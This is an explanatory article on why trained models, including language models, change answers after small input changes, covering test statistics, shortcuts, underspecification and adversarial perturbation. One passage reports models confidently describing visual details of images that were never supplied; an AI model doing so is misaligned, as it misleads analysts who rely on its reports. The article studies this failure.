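# Brittleness of machine learning models under small changes in conditions, and what it means for analytic use

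## Trained models, operating conditions and analytic work

A machine learning model is brittle if it tends to give a different or wrong answer after a small change that should have made no difference. For example, a program that sorts incoming documents into "urgent" and "routine" might label a report "urgent" one day. The next day, a clerk pastes in the same report from an email, where the email software has broken one sentence across two lines, and the program labels it "routine". The words are identical, and a person reading both versions might not notice the difference.

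That case is invented, but *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) documents a similar one in classifiers that estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a Russian text. The researchers removed the emphasis markers (the symbols that make words bold or italic) from one document. The software strips out these symbols before it analyses the wording, so the remaining 14,485 characters were identical in both versions. Yet the result changed in all six classifiers, with the estimated probability of machine authorship falling from 0.97 or more to 0.23 or less. This happened because the software also counts emphasised passages, which fell from 76 to none, and because the edit changed how it divided the text between headings and prose. Both sets of numbers go into the classifier. Heavy use of bold may well be a fair clue to machine authorship, but removing it does not change who wrote the text.

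### What a trained model is

A classifier of this kind is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple one turns a document into a list of counts (such as the number of line breaks or how often each word occurs), multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "urgent" if the total passes a threshold. The weights are the parameters. A neural network stacks many steps of roughly this sort, and a large one has billions of parameters.

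Nobody sets these numbers by hand. The developer collects examples together with their right answers, starts from arbitrary parameters, measures how far the outputs are from the answers, and nudges every parameter in the direction that shrinks the error, over and over. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make the average penalty

(1/n) Σ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

as small as possible. Here xᵢ is the i-th of n examples, yᵢ its right answer, f_θ(xᵢ) the model's output, and ℓ the penalty for the distance between output and answer. Nothing in the formula refers to what makes a document urgent. It rewards whatever brings the outputs closer to the answers on those n examples.

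### What a held-out test measures

A model can score well on its training examples by fitting quirks specific to them, so developers hold some examples back for testing. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They gave a language model 1,000 items in each of ten layouts and recorded the model's internal values each time. They then trained a small classifier on 800 records per layout to identify the layout from those values, and tested it on the other 200. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they analysed.

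A model's score on held-out test items estimates the probability p that it gets a new item right, provided that the test items and the items the model is later used on all come independently from the same source. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed. Under this assumption, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n) for n test items. If a document classifier gets 92% of 1,000 test documents right, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, and the true figure very probably lies within 1.7 points of 92. This calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works, which is a large part of why held-out testing became the standard method.

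The layout classifier's performance depends on the source of its items. If an item has an eleventh layout, the classifier will label it as one of its ten layouts, because those are its only possible outputs. The 98% figure is still correct, but it applies only to those ten layouts.

The same holds for documents. If a share w of the documents in use is of a kind that the test set lacked, then

accuracy in use = (1 − w) · p_old + w · p_new,

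and the test estimates p_old while carrying no information about p_new. Say that 30% of documents start to arrive with broken lines and the model gets only 60% of those right. Accuracy drops from 92% to about 82%, and the score in the model's documentation still reads 92. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. A developer cannot rule it out beforehand, since the documents in question do not exist yet.

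### Language models, prompts and agents

A language model is a trained model that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a space or a line break. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a whole answer.

When someone uses a language model to label documents, the prompt (the text the user supplies) usually contains an instruction, perhaps a few solved examples, and the document, with a separator between the parts. Changing the separator can change the answers a good deal. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), researchers put 500 opinion questions to a language model in several layouts. About half the answers agreed with the opinion when the separator was a line break, but 92% disagreed when it was a double vertical bar. In *perturber*, which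 describes an IBM tool for making harmless edits to text, Tran (2026) offers an explanation based on tokens. An edit that preserves the meaning still changes the sequence of tokens the model receives. For example, a hard line break left mid-sentence after pasting from an email puts a newline token inside a phrase.

Prompts also limit what a held-out test can show. An evaluator who runs 1,000 documents through a single prompt has a sample of only one prompt. Reporting results for a single prompt format was nonetheless standard practice when Sclar and colleagues wrote.

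An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools it can use, such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. The model outputs a request, the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and this repeats until the model outputs a final answer. The user writes the first prompt, and everything after that depends on what the earlier steps returned.

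### Boundary conditions and operating conditions

Engineers first meet the term "boundary conditions" when solving equations. The equation for the steady temperature along a uniform metal bar has infinitely many solutions, each a straight line. Fixing the temperature at the two ends leaves only one. Those fixed values are the boundary conditions, and the solution holds only for them. Engineers also use the term more loosely for the limits within which a design or calculation holds, such as the maximum wind speed at which a crane may lift.

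A trained model's boundary conditions are the limits on its operating conditions within which its tested performance can be expected to hold. The crane's makers understand the forces involved and can calculate where lifting becomes unsafe, but people mostly find the limits of a sizeable trained model by trying things. A held-out test defines those limits only implicitly, through whatever happened to be in the test set.

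Operating conditions take in everything about a model's use that can vary:

- The form of the input can change through spelling, spacing, layout or file type. The catalogue that Tran built for text alone has 68 separate edits in eleven families.
- So can the arrangement of the prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, changed only the order of the labels and the order and placement of the solved examples. Each of the ten leading models they tested changed some of its answers in response to each of these.
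- A new camera, scanner, microphone or laboratory instrument may record the same scene or sample differently, and so may the old one in other light or weather.
- Place matters too. In AFCEA's *Smashing the Brittleness of Machine Learning*, an interview published by an American association for military communications, Eric Davis of the research company Galois recalls models built to study lead poisoning in Chicago. They were very hard to move to Cincinnati, Washington or Pittsburgh.
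- Time passes after training ends, and vocabulary, prices, diseases and the habits of people who want to avoid detection all move on.
- Settings and software include how much randomness enters the choice of tokens, which libraries and chips run the model, and any clean-up step in front of it, like the one in the Russian case.
- Suppliers replace models with newer versions, sometimes behind an unchanged name.

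The user chooses the model, the prompt, the settings, and the rule for coding the model's answers. Together these choices make up a configuration. Many of the other operating conditions can change without anyone choosing to change them.

### Analytic work as a chain

Analytic work, such as intelligence analysis and social or medical research, turns data into findings that other people rely on. Most of it follows the same steps. Suppose an aid agency wants to know whether attacks on its convoys are increasing. Its analysts collect news reports and messages from field offices, select the ones about convoys, label each by type of incident, estimate the number of attacks per month, judge whether a rise is real and what might explain it, and report to the person who decides whether the convoys leave. A model can do any of these steps, and its mistakes pass to the next one.

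Analysts most need warning that a tool is operating outside its range when it is used to collect and sort documents. A document that the filter drops never reaches a person, so nobody later in the process can catch the error. If a field office redesigns its reporting form and the filter stops picking up its messages, the lack of reports will look like peace in that office's area.

Repeatability is the most important requirement for labelling. The same message should get the same label in March and in September, whichever analyst runs the tool. Otherwise, an apparent change in the messages from one month to another may only reflect variation between runs.

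Estimates can tolerate considerable error as long as analysts know its size and it stays constant. A labeller that misses one attack in ten every month undercounts the total but gets the trend right, and a simple correction fixes the total. But if a major news source changes its page layout and the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, a thousand real attacks per period produce a count of 900 in one period and 700 in the next. The count falls by 22% even though the number of attacks has not changed.

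These problems also affect the judging step. An analyst weighing the count against a driver's contradictory account has to know how far to trust the count for these documents in this month, and a score from last year's test set may be a poor guide. Readers of the final report usually cannot see the tool, so the report has to give an error figure that applies to the data in hand, and a second team should be able to rerun the work and get the same result. Intelligence services have written professional standards that cover some of these requirements.

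### The word "brittle"

Before neural networks became a commercial technology, people already complained that software gave no warning of its limits. In the 1980s the leading form of applied artificial intelligence was the expert system, a program that stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, wrote that these programs were "brittle" because hardly any of them had the common sense of an ordinary person. He meant that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and that "they usually don't recognize their own limitations".

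McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and meningitis. When used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and on a par with specialists. When a user entered a bacterium identified only after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response", which at least warned the user. But when a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. MYCIN's rules could not refer to illness or death. A competent user could compensate, he noted, because a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

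A year later Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted McCarthy's passage and named brittleness in the face of unforeseen problems as one of two major limits on building large software. They proposed spending a decade assembling a vast store of everyday facts and rules of thumb. They also considered machine learning, but concluded that it had difficulty scaling up without such a store.

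Machine learning did scale up, but the term "brittle" is still used to describe it. In *The Surprising Brittleness of AI*, Cummings applies it to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. She defines an algorithm as brittle when it cannot generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Her examples are snow covering part of a lane marking, a branch covering part of a traffic sign, and a sentence spoken in an Appalachian accent. In October 2020 CNA, an American research organisation that began in naval analysis, wrote that systems able to play the board game Go above human level still struggle when someone adds a single row to the board. In the AFCEA interview, Davis expects machine learning to overcome the problem as it matures, as he thinks software engineering and cybersecurity did, though he concedes that failures are hard to predict.

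The term "brittleness" has widened to include failures within a system's intended task. MYCIN's advice on cholera was an earlier kind of failure, since the disease was outside the field its designers had planned for. A car's vision system that misses a lane marking under a little snow is failing at the job it was built to do.

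## What counts as brittleness

A model is brittle when a small change in operating conditions changes its output even though the right answer stays the same. This happened with the Russian document that lost its emphasis markers.

In symbols, let x be the original input, x′ the changed one, f the model and o the right answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call o the "oracle", which might be a human decision-maker. A brittle failure is then a case where

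x′ is close to x, o(x′) = o(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x).

If the output is a probability, a small change in conditions nearly always shifts it a little, so the user has to decide how large a shift counts as brittleness. A fall from 0.97 to 0.23 counts under any sensible threshold.

Under this definition, a model can be brittle even when its first output is wrong. A harmless edit that turns a wrong answer into a right one is also a bad sign, because the next edit may turn it back. An item flip is a single case whose output changes between correct and incorrect when only the conditions change. A change from one wrong option to another is a changed answer but not an item flip.

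### How small is small?

One yardstick is numerical distance. A photograph reaches a model as a list of numbers, and the distance between two photographs can be the largest difference between any two corresponding numbers. The model's local sensitivity is then the smallest L for which

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

for every x′ within some radius of x. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. Say a model labels a photograph "damaged building" when its score exceeds 0.5, a particular photograph scores 0.56, and L is 2. No change smaller than 0.03 in every pixel can flip the label, provided that 0.03 is within the radius. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses this kind of argument, with L fixed at 1, to get a guaranteed minimum for a classifier's accuracy under small changes.

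Numerical distance works badly for text. "The convoy is not under attack" and "The convoy is now under attack" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the meaning.

Sameness of meaning is a better test there, but someone has to judge it. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count an edit as meaning-preserving if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information the model needs to answer. They had a language model check 100 examples for each pairing of a benchmark with a type of edit. Three experts also checked 35 examples per pairing for the riskiest types, such as typing errors and deleted words. The edit kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. Whether an edit meets this criterion depends on the task. Adding "reportedly" to "gunmen attacked the convoy" doesn't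 matter to an analyst labelling the type of incident, but it does to one grading how certain the report is.

Once the user has settled on a set U(x) of allowed changes to each input, whether by distance or by meaning, the strictest measure is worst-case accuracy:

(1/n) Σ min over x′ in U(xᵢ) of 1[ f(x′) = yᵢ ].

The bracket is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an item scores only if the model gets every allowed version right. Enlarging the set of allowed versions can lower this figure but never raise it, so the figure can't be interpreted without a description of the set. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) reports that most studies assume performance should hold up on altered inputs without specifying which alterations or real-world conditions they mean. Users may not know either, and the theory in *Simplifying Adversarially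 Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) allows for a user who is ambivalent about exactly which changes to guard against.

Evaluators can rarely try every allowed change, so measured worst-case accuracy tends to be too high. *Maya a1* (2026) illustrates this with a model that sometimes changes its pick from a list when the options are reordered. Testing two random orderings exposed 77% of the unstable items among three-option questions but only 48% among twelve-option questions. Testing four orderings exposed 82% of the unstable twelve-option items.

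Both of these measures compare two versions of one input. If a new camera or a new year brings different scenes, the inputs can't be paired, so the evaluator has to compare two populations of cases, P from testing and Q from use. The usual measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on P minus accuracy on Q. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly defines robustness to distribution shift as the ability to generalise to data from a distribution other than the training one. In this comparison, "the right answer stays the same" means that the rule linking a case to its answer stays the same.

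One measure of the distance between P and Q is total variation, the largest difference between the probability of any set of cases under P and under Q. The drop in accuracy cannot exceed it. If 30% of the documents in use are of a new kind, total variation is at most 0.3 and accuracy can fall by at most 30 points. In the earlier example with broken lines, accuracy fell by about ten points.

The distance between two distributions doesn't reliably show whether people would call a change small. If a new scanner leaves a faint trace on every image, the old and new populations have no images in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1, its maximum, though a radiologist might see no difference. A model can also succeed on a case far from its training data. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sorts robot trials both by outcome and by whether the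 situation was unfamiliar, because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation and fail in a familiar one.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings and gets 80 right each time. It may have got the same 80 right both times, or it may have lost 20 of its right answers and gained 20 others. In the second case, 40 answers changed between right and wrong, but the average stayed the same.

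| | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both wordings | 80 | 60 |
| Right under the first wording only | 0 | 20 |
| Right under the second wording only | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong under both wordings | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy on second wording ÷ accuracy on first | 1 | 1 |
| Share of variance due to wording | 0% | 62.5% |

Forty is the limit because equal scores require the model to gain as many items as it loses, and it can only gain items it first got wrong. In general, if accuracy is A under both wordings, the share of items that flip is at most 2 · min(A, 1 − A). The limit is 10 items in 100 at 95% accuracy and all 100 at 50%. Worst-case accuracy over the two wordings is the top row of the table, so it reflects the difference that the average does not.

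The row of accuracy ratios follows a measure of robustness to rewording from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The measure is an agent's accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Both columns get a perfect score, but that score is wrong for the second column, where 40 items flipped.

The variance figures use a method from Romanou and colleagues. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They split its variance in two:

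Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item is the variance of the items' average scores, and V_prompt is the average variance within an item across wordings. With 80% of answers correct, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In the right-hand column, 40% of the items are right half the time, each with a variance of 0.25, so V_prompt is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 62.5% of the total.

Individual answers can flip between correct and incorrect while average accuracy stays steady. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed copies of themselves, made by methods such as storing the parameters less precisely. Even where accuracy was similar, some answers had changed from correct to incorrect, and a similar proportion had changed from incorrect to correct. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that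 researchers who study retrained models call such disagreement "churn" or "negative flips".

The model also tends to be less accurate on items whose answers flip. In *Maya a1*, the base model averaged 41.6% accuracy on the 245 items whose answers changed with option order and 78.6% on the rest. But *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out that an item is also stable when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

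### Error, lack of skill, noise and drift

A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question is making an ordinary error. If it does so on a whole class of questions, it probably lacks the skill. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) makes this distinction for AI agents by repeating tasks. It treats tasks that an agent always fails as gaps in capability, and tasks with mixed outcomes as signs that the agent is capable but unreliable. The distinction is harder to make with multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options will sometimes be right, and its answers will change often.

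Nondeterminism produces flips even when conditions do not change. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models repeatedly choose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions. The verdict flipped about 14% of the time on average. Many questions had no flips, but one had a flip rate of 56%.

If a model gets an item right with probability p on each independent run, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. In the 80-of-100 example, a model with p = 0.8 on every item would on average lose 16 items and gain 16 on a rerun, so 32 answers would flip without any change of wording. People show the same effect. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015) calculates that when students with a true score of 50% retake a test without having learned anything, nearly 18% of answers go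 from right to wrong and as many go the other way.

Before attributing changed answers to wording, an evaluator needs to measure the noise floor, which is how often answers change when the prompt is rerun without rewording. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compression, estimates this floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with its inputs in other orders and batch sizes. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they describe V_prompt as an upper bound on the effect of wording. The floor can be low. In *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), 91.3% of model-question pairs gave identical answers on all 20 runs.

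Drift involves a larger change in conditions than brittleness does, and it often changes the right answer too. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) uses "concept drift" for when the historical data behind a model no longer reflect the population. If a militia joins the national army in June, "non-state armed group" is the right label in May and the wrong one in July, and a model that keeps using it is out of date. A model is brittle if its accuracy collapses when a news agency moves its dateline to a new position, since the right labels stay the same.

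### Reliability and robustness

Brittleness is a lack of robustness to small changes. Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025), in *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, attribute failures either to a lack of reliability or to a lack of robustness. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to machine learning in healthcare, defines a reliable system as one that performs satisfactorily under specific, unaltered operating conditions, and a robust system as one that does so despite changes in those conditions.

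*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) turns the distinction into formulas. Let Op(x) be the probability that x is the next input the user submits. Unreliability is the probability of an error on that next input:

λ = Σ Op(x) · 1[ f(x) is wrong ],

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. Robustness concerns a small region around one input, and is the probability that an input from that region receives a given label. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust and quite unreliable. Robustness supports a claim of reliability only if the label in question is the correct one.

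Because λ weights errors by use, it depends on the user as much as on the model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this point in its title. A classifier that fails on every document containing a table, and on no others, would have an error rate of 1% in an office where 1% of documents contain a table and 40% in an office where 40% do.

Whether a failure counts as poor robustness or poor reliability depends on which conditions the user specifies. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) observes that in conventional airborne software, a lack of robustness counts as a fault in the requirements, which should have covered abnormal inputs. It proposes including such inputs in the specified conditions and separating the error due to poor robustness from the rest of the total error. On that approach, if an agency lists broken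 lines among its normal conditions, failures on them count against reliability.

Usage varies, though. Rabanser and colleagues make robustness one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency under identical conditions, predictability and safety. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs, so an agent that fails every time gets the maximum score of 1. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* warns that a model that does well on one reliability metric may not be reliable more broadly.

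### When a small change should matter

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state lead to very different outcomes. If a gap of one millimetre doubles every day, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 days. A forecasting model whose 20-day prediction changes completely after a one-millimetre change to its input may be tracking the system correctly. This does not count as brittleness because the right answer changed too, though the forecast may still be useless. In work announced by the University of Cambridge, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2026) found that short-term prediction of chaotic systems was accurate but long-term prediction was fundamentally unreliable.

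Some weather models are not sensitive enough to small changes in their starting conditions. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI models and found that they were poor at reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors. Scoring these models only on how little their forecasts change would reward this defect. It is fairer to compare the change in a forecast with how much the real atmosphere would have changed.

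Borderline cases are also difficult because any classifier that uses more than one label has to switch between labels somewhere. If a fever starts at 38.0 degrees, readings of 37.9 and 38.0 should get different labels. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) makes the same point about Lipschitz constants. If two training examples of different classes are very close together, a classifier that gets both right must have a large Lipschitz constant near them. For example, a score that has to rise from 0 to 1 over a distance d needs a constant of at least 1/d.

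How often a small change alters the correct label depends on the data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to every change smaller than r. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* reports that, in the image collections researchers have checked, r was typically three to seven times the size of the changes used in robustness tests. Changes that small don't alter the correct label, so a flip in the model's prediction reflects a model error. Text has no such gap, because changing a single letter, as from "now" to "not", can change the correct label.

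A model can also be brittle on borderline cases. A message about a scuffle at a checkpoint might reasonably count as an attack or not. New information about injuries may justify changing the label, but a line break adds no information, so a model that changes the label because of one is brittle even if both labels are defensible.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring a change that should matter. Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance. The correct answer changes, o(x′) ≠ o(x), but the model's output stays the same, f(x′) = f(x). They trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, but they found directions in which they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. They also built images that visibly showed different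 objects but for which an image classifier output exactly the same probabilities across all 1,000 of its categories.

Training against brittleness can make this problem worse. A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), reports that classifiers trained to withstand small numerical changes were more vulnerable than other classifiers to changes that altered the right answer. A test made up only of edits that preserve the right answer would miss the problem, and the classifier that always answers "dog" would pass it. An agency testing its convoy filter therefore needs pairs where the output should change, such as "not under attack" and "now under attack", as well as pairs where it should stay the same.

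## Why a model that passes its tests can depend on small details

Two models can give the same answers on a held-out test for different reasons. Suppose field offices report attacks on one form and routine journeys on another. A convoy filter could score 92% by picking up words that describe violence, or by recognising the form. Because the test documents use the same two forms, the agency cannot tell which kind of filter it has until an office redesigns its form.

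Some explanations for this dependence concern the training data and what those data leave undetermined, others concern the large number of inputs a model combines, and one concerns what any training algorithm can compute. The evidence is strongest for the explanations based on the training data.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right, like the form in the convoy example. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape.

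A model could classify those training pictures correctly in at least three ways: by the object's shape, by its position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Neither the training formula nor a held-out set with the same arrangement favours shape over the other two.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Identifying the hospital can be enough for high accuracy. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and pneumonia appears in 80% of the scans from the first and 10% of those from the second. A model that always answers "pneumonia" for the first hospital and "healthy" for the second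 is right 85% of the time, even though it ignores the lungs.

More data of the same kind does not help, because even ten times as many scans from those two hospitals would contain the same clue. Evaluators can instead test for a shortcut by removing the evidence the model is supposed to use. A model that relies on a shortcut should still keep much of its score.

### Medical image questions without the images

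Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran this test on six models that accept both text and images. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. They then removed the images. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three of the models.

| Model | NEJM, with → without image | JAMA, with → without image | 175 NEJM questions that need the image, with → without |
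|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 → 65.0 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 61.7 → 37.7 |

The first two columns of scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a case description can contain enough information for a legitimate diagnosis without the image. The last column is stronger evidence, because clinicians agreed that those 175 questions required the image and the researchers checked that the text contained no clues. Random guessing would score 20%, with a standard error of about 3 points, so 37.7% is far above chance. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably what a user would want.

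Some of the extra points came from the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%. With the image, the same replacement raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%. So the model used the image when it had one and otherwise relied on familiar combinations of question and options. When the options were shuffled, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the image and eight more with it. Gu and colleagues accept that shifts of that size may be partly chance.

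Another test replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. This is the excessive invariance described in the previous section, a failure to respond to a change that matters, though the new images may also have been harder to read.

These clues may come from memory, since many of the questions are on the public internet. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed that this was unlikely for another benchmark, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. They took a small text-only model released a year before the benchmark appeared and trained it further on the benchmark's public training questions, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading image-reading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Patterns shared by the training and test questions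 were enough to produce these scores.

The same researchers report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. That ratio overstates the problem because it includes correct guesses. A model that scores 75% on four-option questions would keep a third of its accuracy by guessing at random. It is more worrying for analysts that the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, on average, when the researchers asked about images they had not supplied. In a pipeline that processes thousands of files, a failed upload could therefore produce a finding where the analyst would expect an error message.

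*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why training tolerates this. Let V be the image, Q the question and A the answer. With the usual penalty for language models, the best model that ignores the image has a higher average penalty than the best model that uses it, by an amount equal to

I(A; V | Q),

the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If that quantity is small, ignoring the image costs almost nothing, and more data from the same source leaves it just as small. The argument's force depends on the subject, though. Across the paper's ten domains, having the image raised accuracy by anything from 1 to 77 percentage points. Where the gain is 77 points, training penalises a model heavily for ignoring the image, and an ordinary test would expose it.

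Shortcuts are also common outside medicine. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns from real image questions and found that even the best of 15 models frequently relied on them. Further training on artificial examples reduced this reliance, including on patterns the models had not seen, but lowered overall performance. A shortcut usually gives the right answer, so a model that stops using it loses some correct answers.

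### Underspecification

The data alone don't determine how a model fails. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that two models with the same design and the same training data often fail in different ways. Training is underspecified when many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in use. A sound model and an unsound one then get the same test score, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets. Some shortcuts differ from this because they improve the test score. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones, and a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the test.

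Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, an infected person transmits the disease at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

r = β − 1/D.

Early case counts can be used to estimate only the growth rate, r. If r is 0.1 per day, a transmission rate (β) of 0.2 per day with an infectious period (D) of 10 days fits the data exactly as well as β = 0.6 with D = 2. But with the first pair, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, or roughly 150,000 people in a city of a million. With the second, it is about 1.5%, or roughly 15,000 people. A forecaster who fits the model by computer will get one of these answers, or another, depending on the starting value of D.

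To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, on pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. They repeated this with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much bigger image collection. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

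| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied about twenty times as much. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on degraded images, so a developer who picked the copy with the best test score would have gained little or no protection against poor performance on them.

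The table also shows that most of the damage from pixelation was common to all 50 copies, whatever their random seed. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, while scores typically differed between copies by two or three. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed explores only a small part of the range of models that fit the data equally well. Some other model in that range might cope much better with pixelation, but none of the 50 copies did.

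"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports that the random seed used in training affected the behavior of models meant for real use. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, trained with different seeds, varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The seed also affected the shortcuts that models learned. Across 100 copies of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are, the correlation between the ratings and the share of women in different jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the copies scored about equally well on the standard test.

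More recent work on language models is more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of small language models to let researchers compare ten seeds at each of five sizes. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that two of the largest models diverged strongly from the rest. But those two had sudden jumps in error during training and performed unusually, so an ordinary test could have identified them. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical pattern and experimental condition. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02. Underspecification should cause large gaps only where the training data don't determine the answer, and ordinary text contains plenty of evidence about grammar.

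### Many small changes added together

A model with thousands of inputs can also be brittle because small effects add up. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results. If each input changes by ηᵢ, the score changes by

Δ = Σ wᵢ ηᵢ.

Let there be 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100 photograph, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. No input may change by more than 0.01. To raise the score as much as possible, an opponent increases every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and decreases every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each input then contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and

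Δ = 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0.

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. Most of the contributions cancel out. The average of Δ is zero and its standard deviation is

0.01 × √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 0.01.

The chosen change moves the model's output a hundred times as far as a typical random change of the same size. In general, the ratio is √n for n inputs with equal-sized weights.

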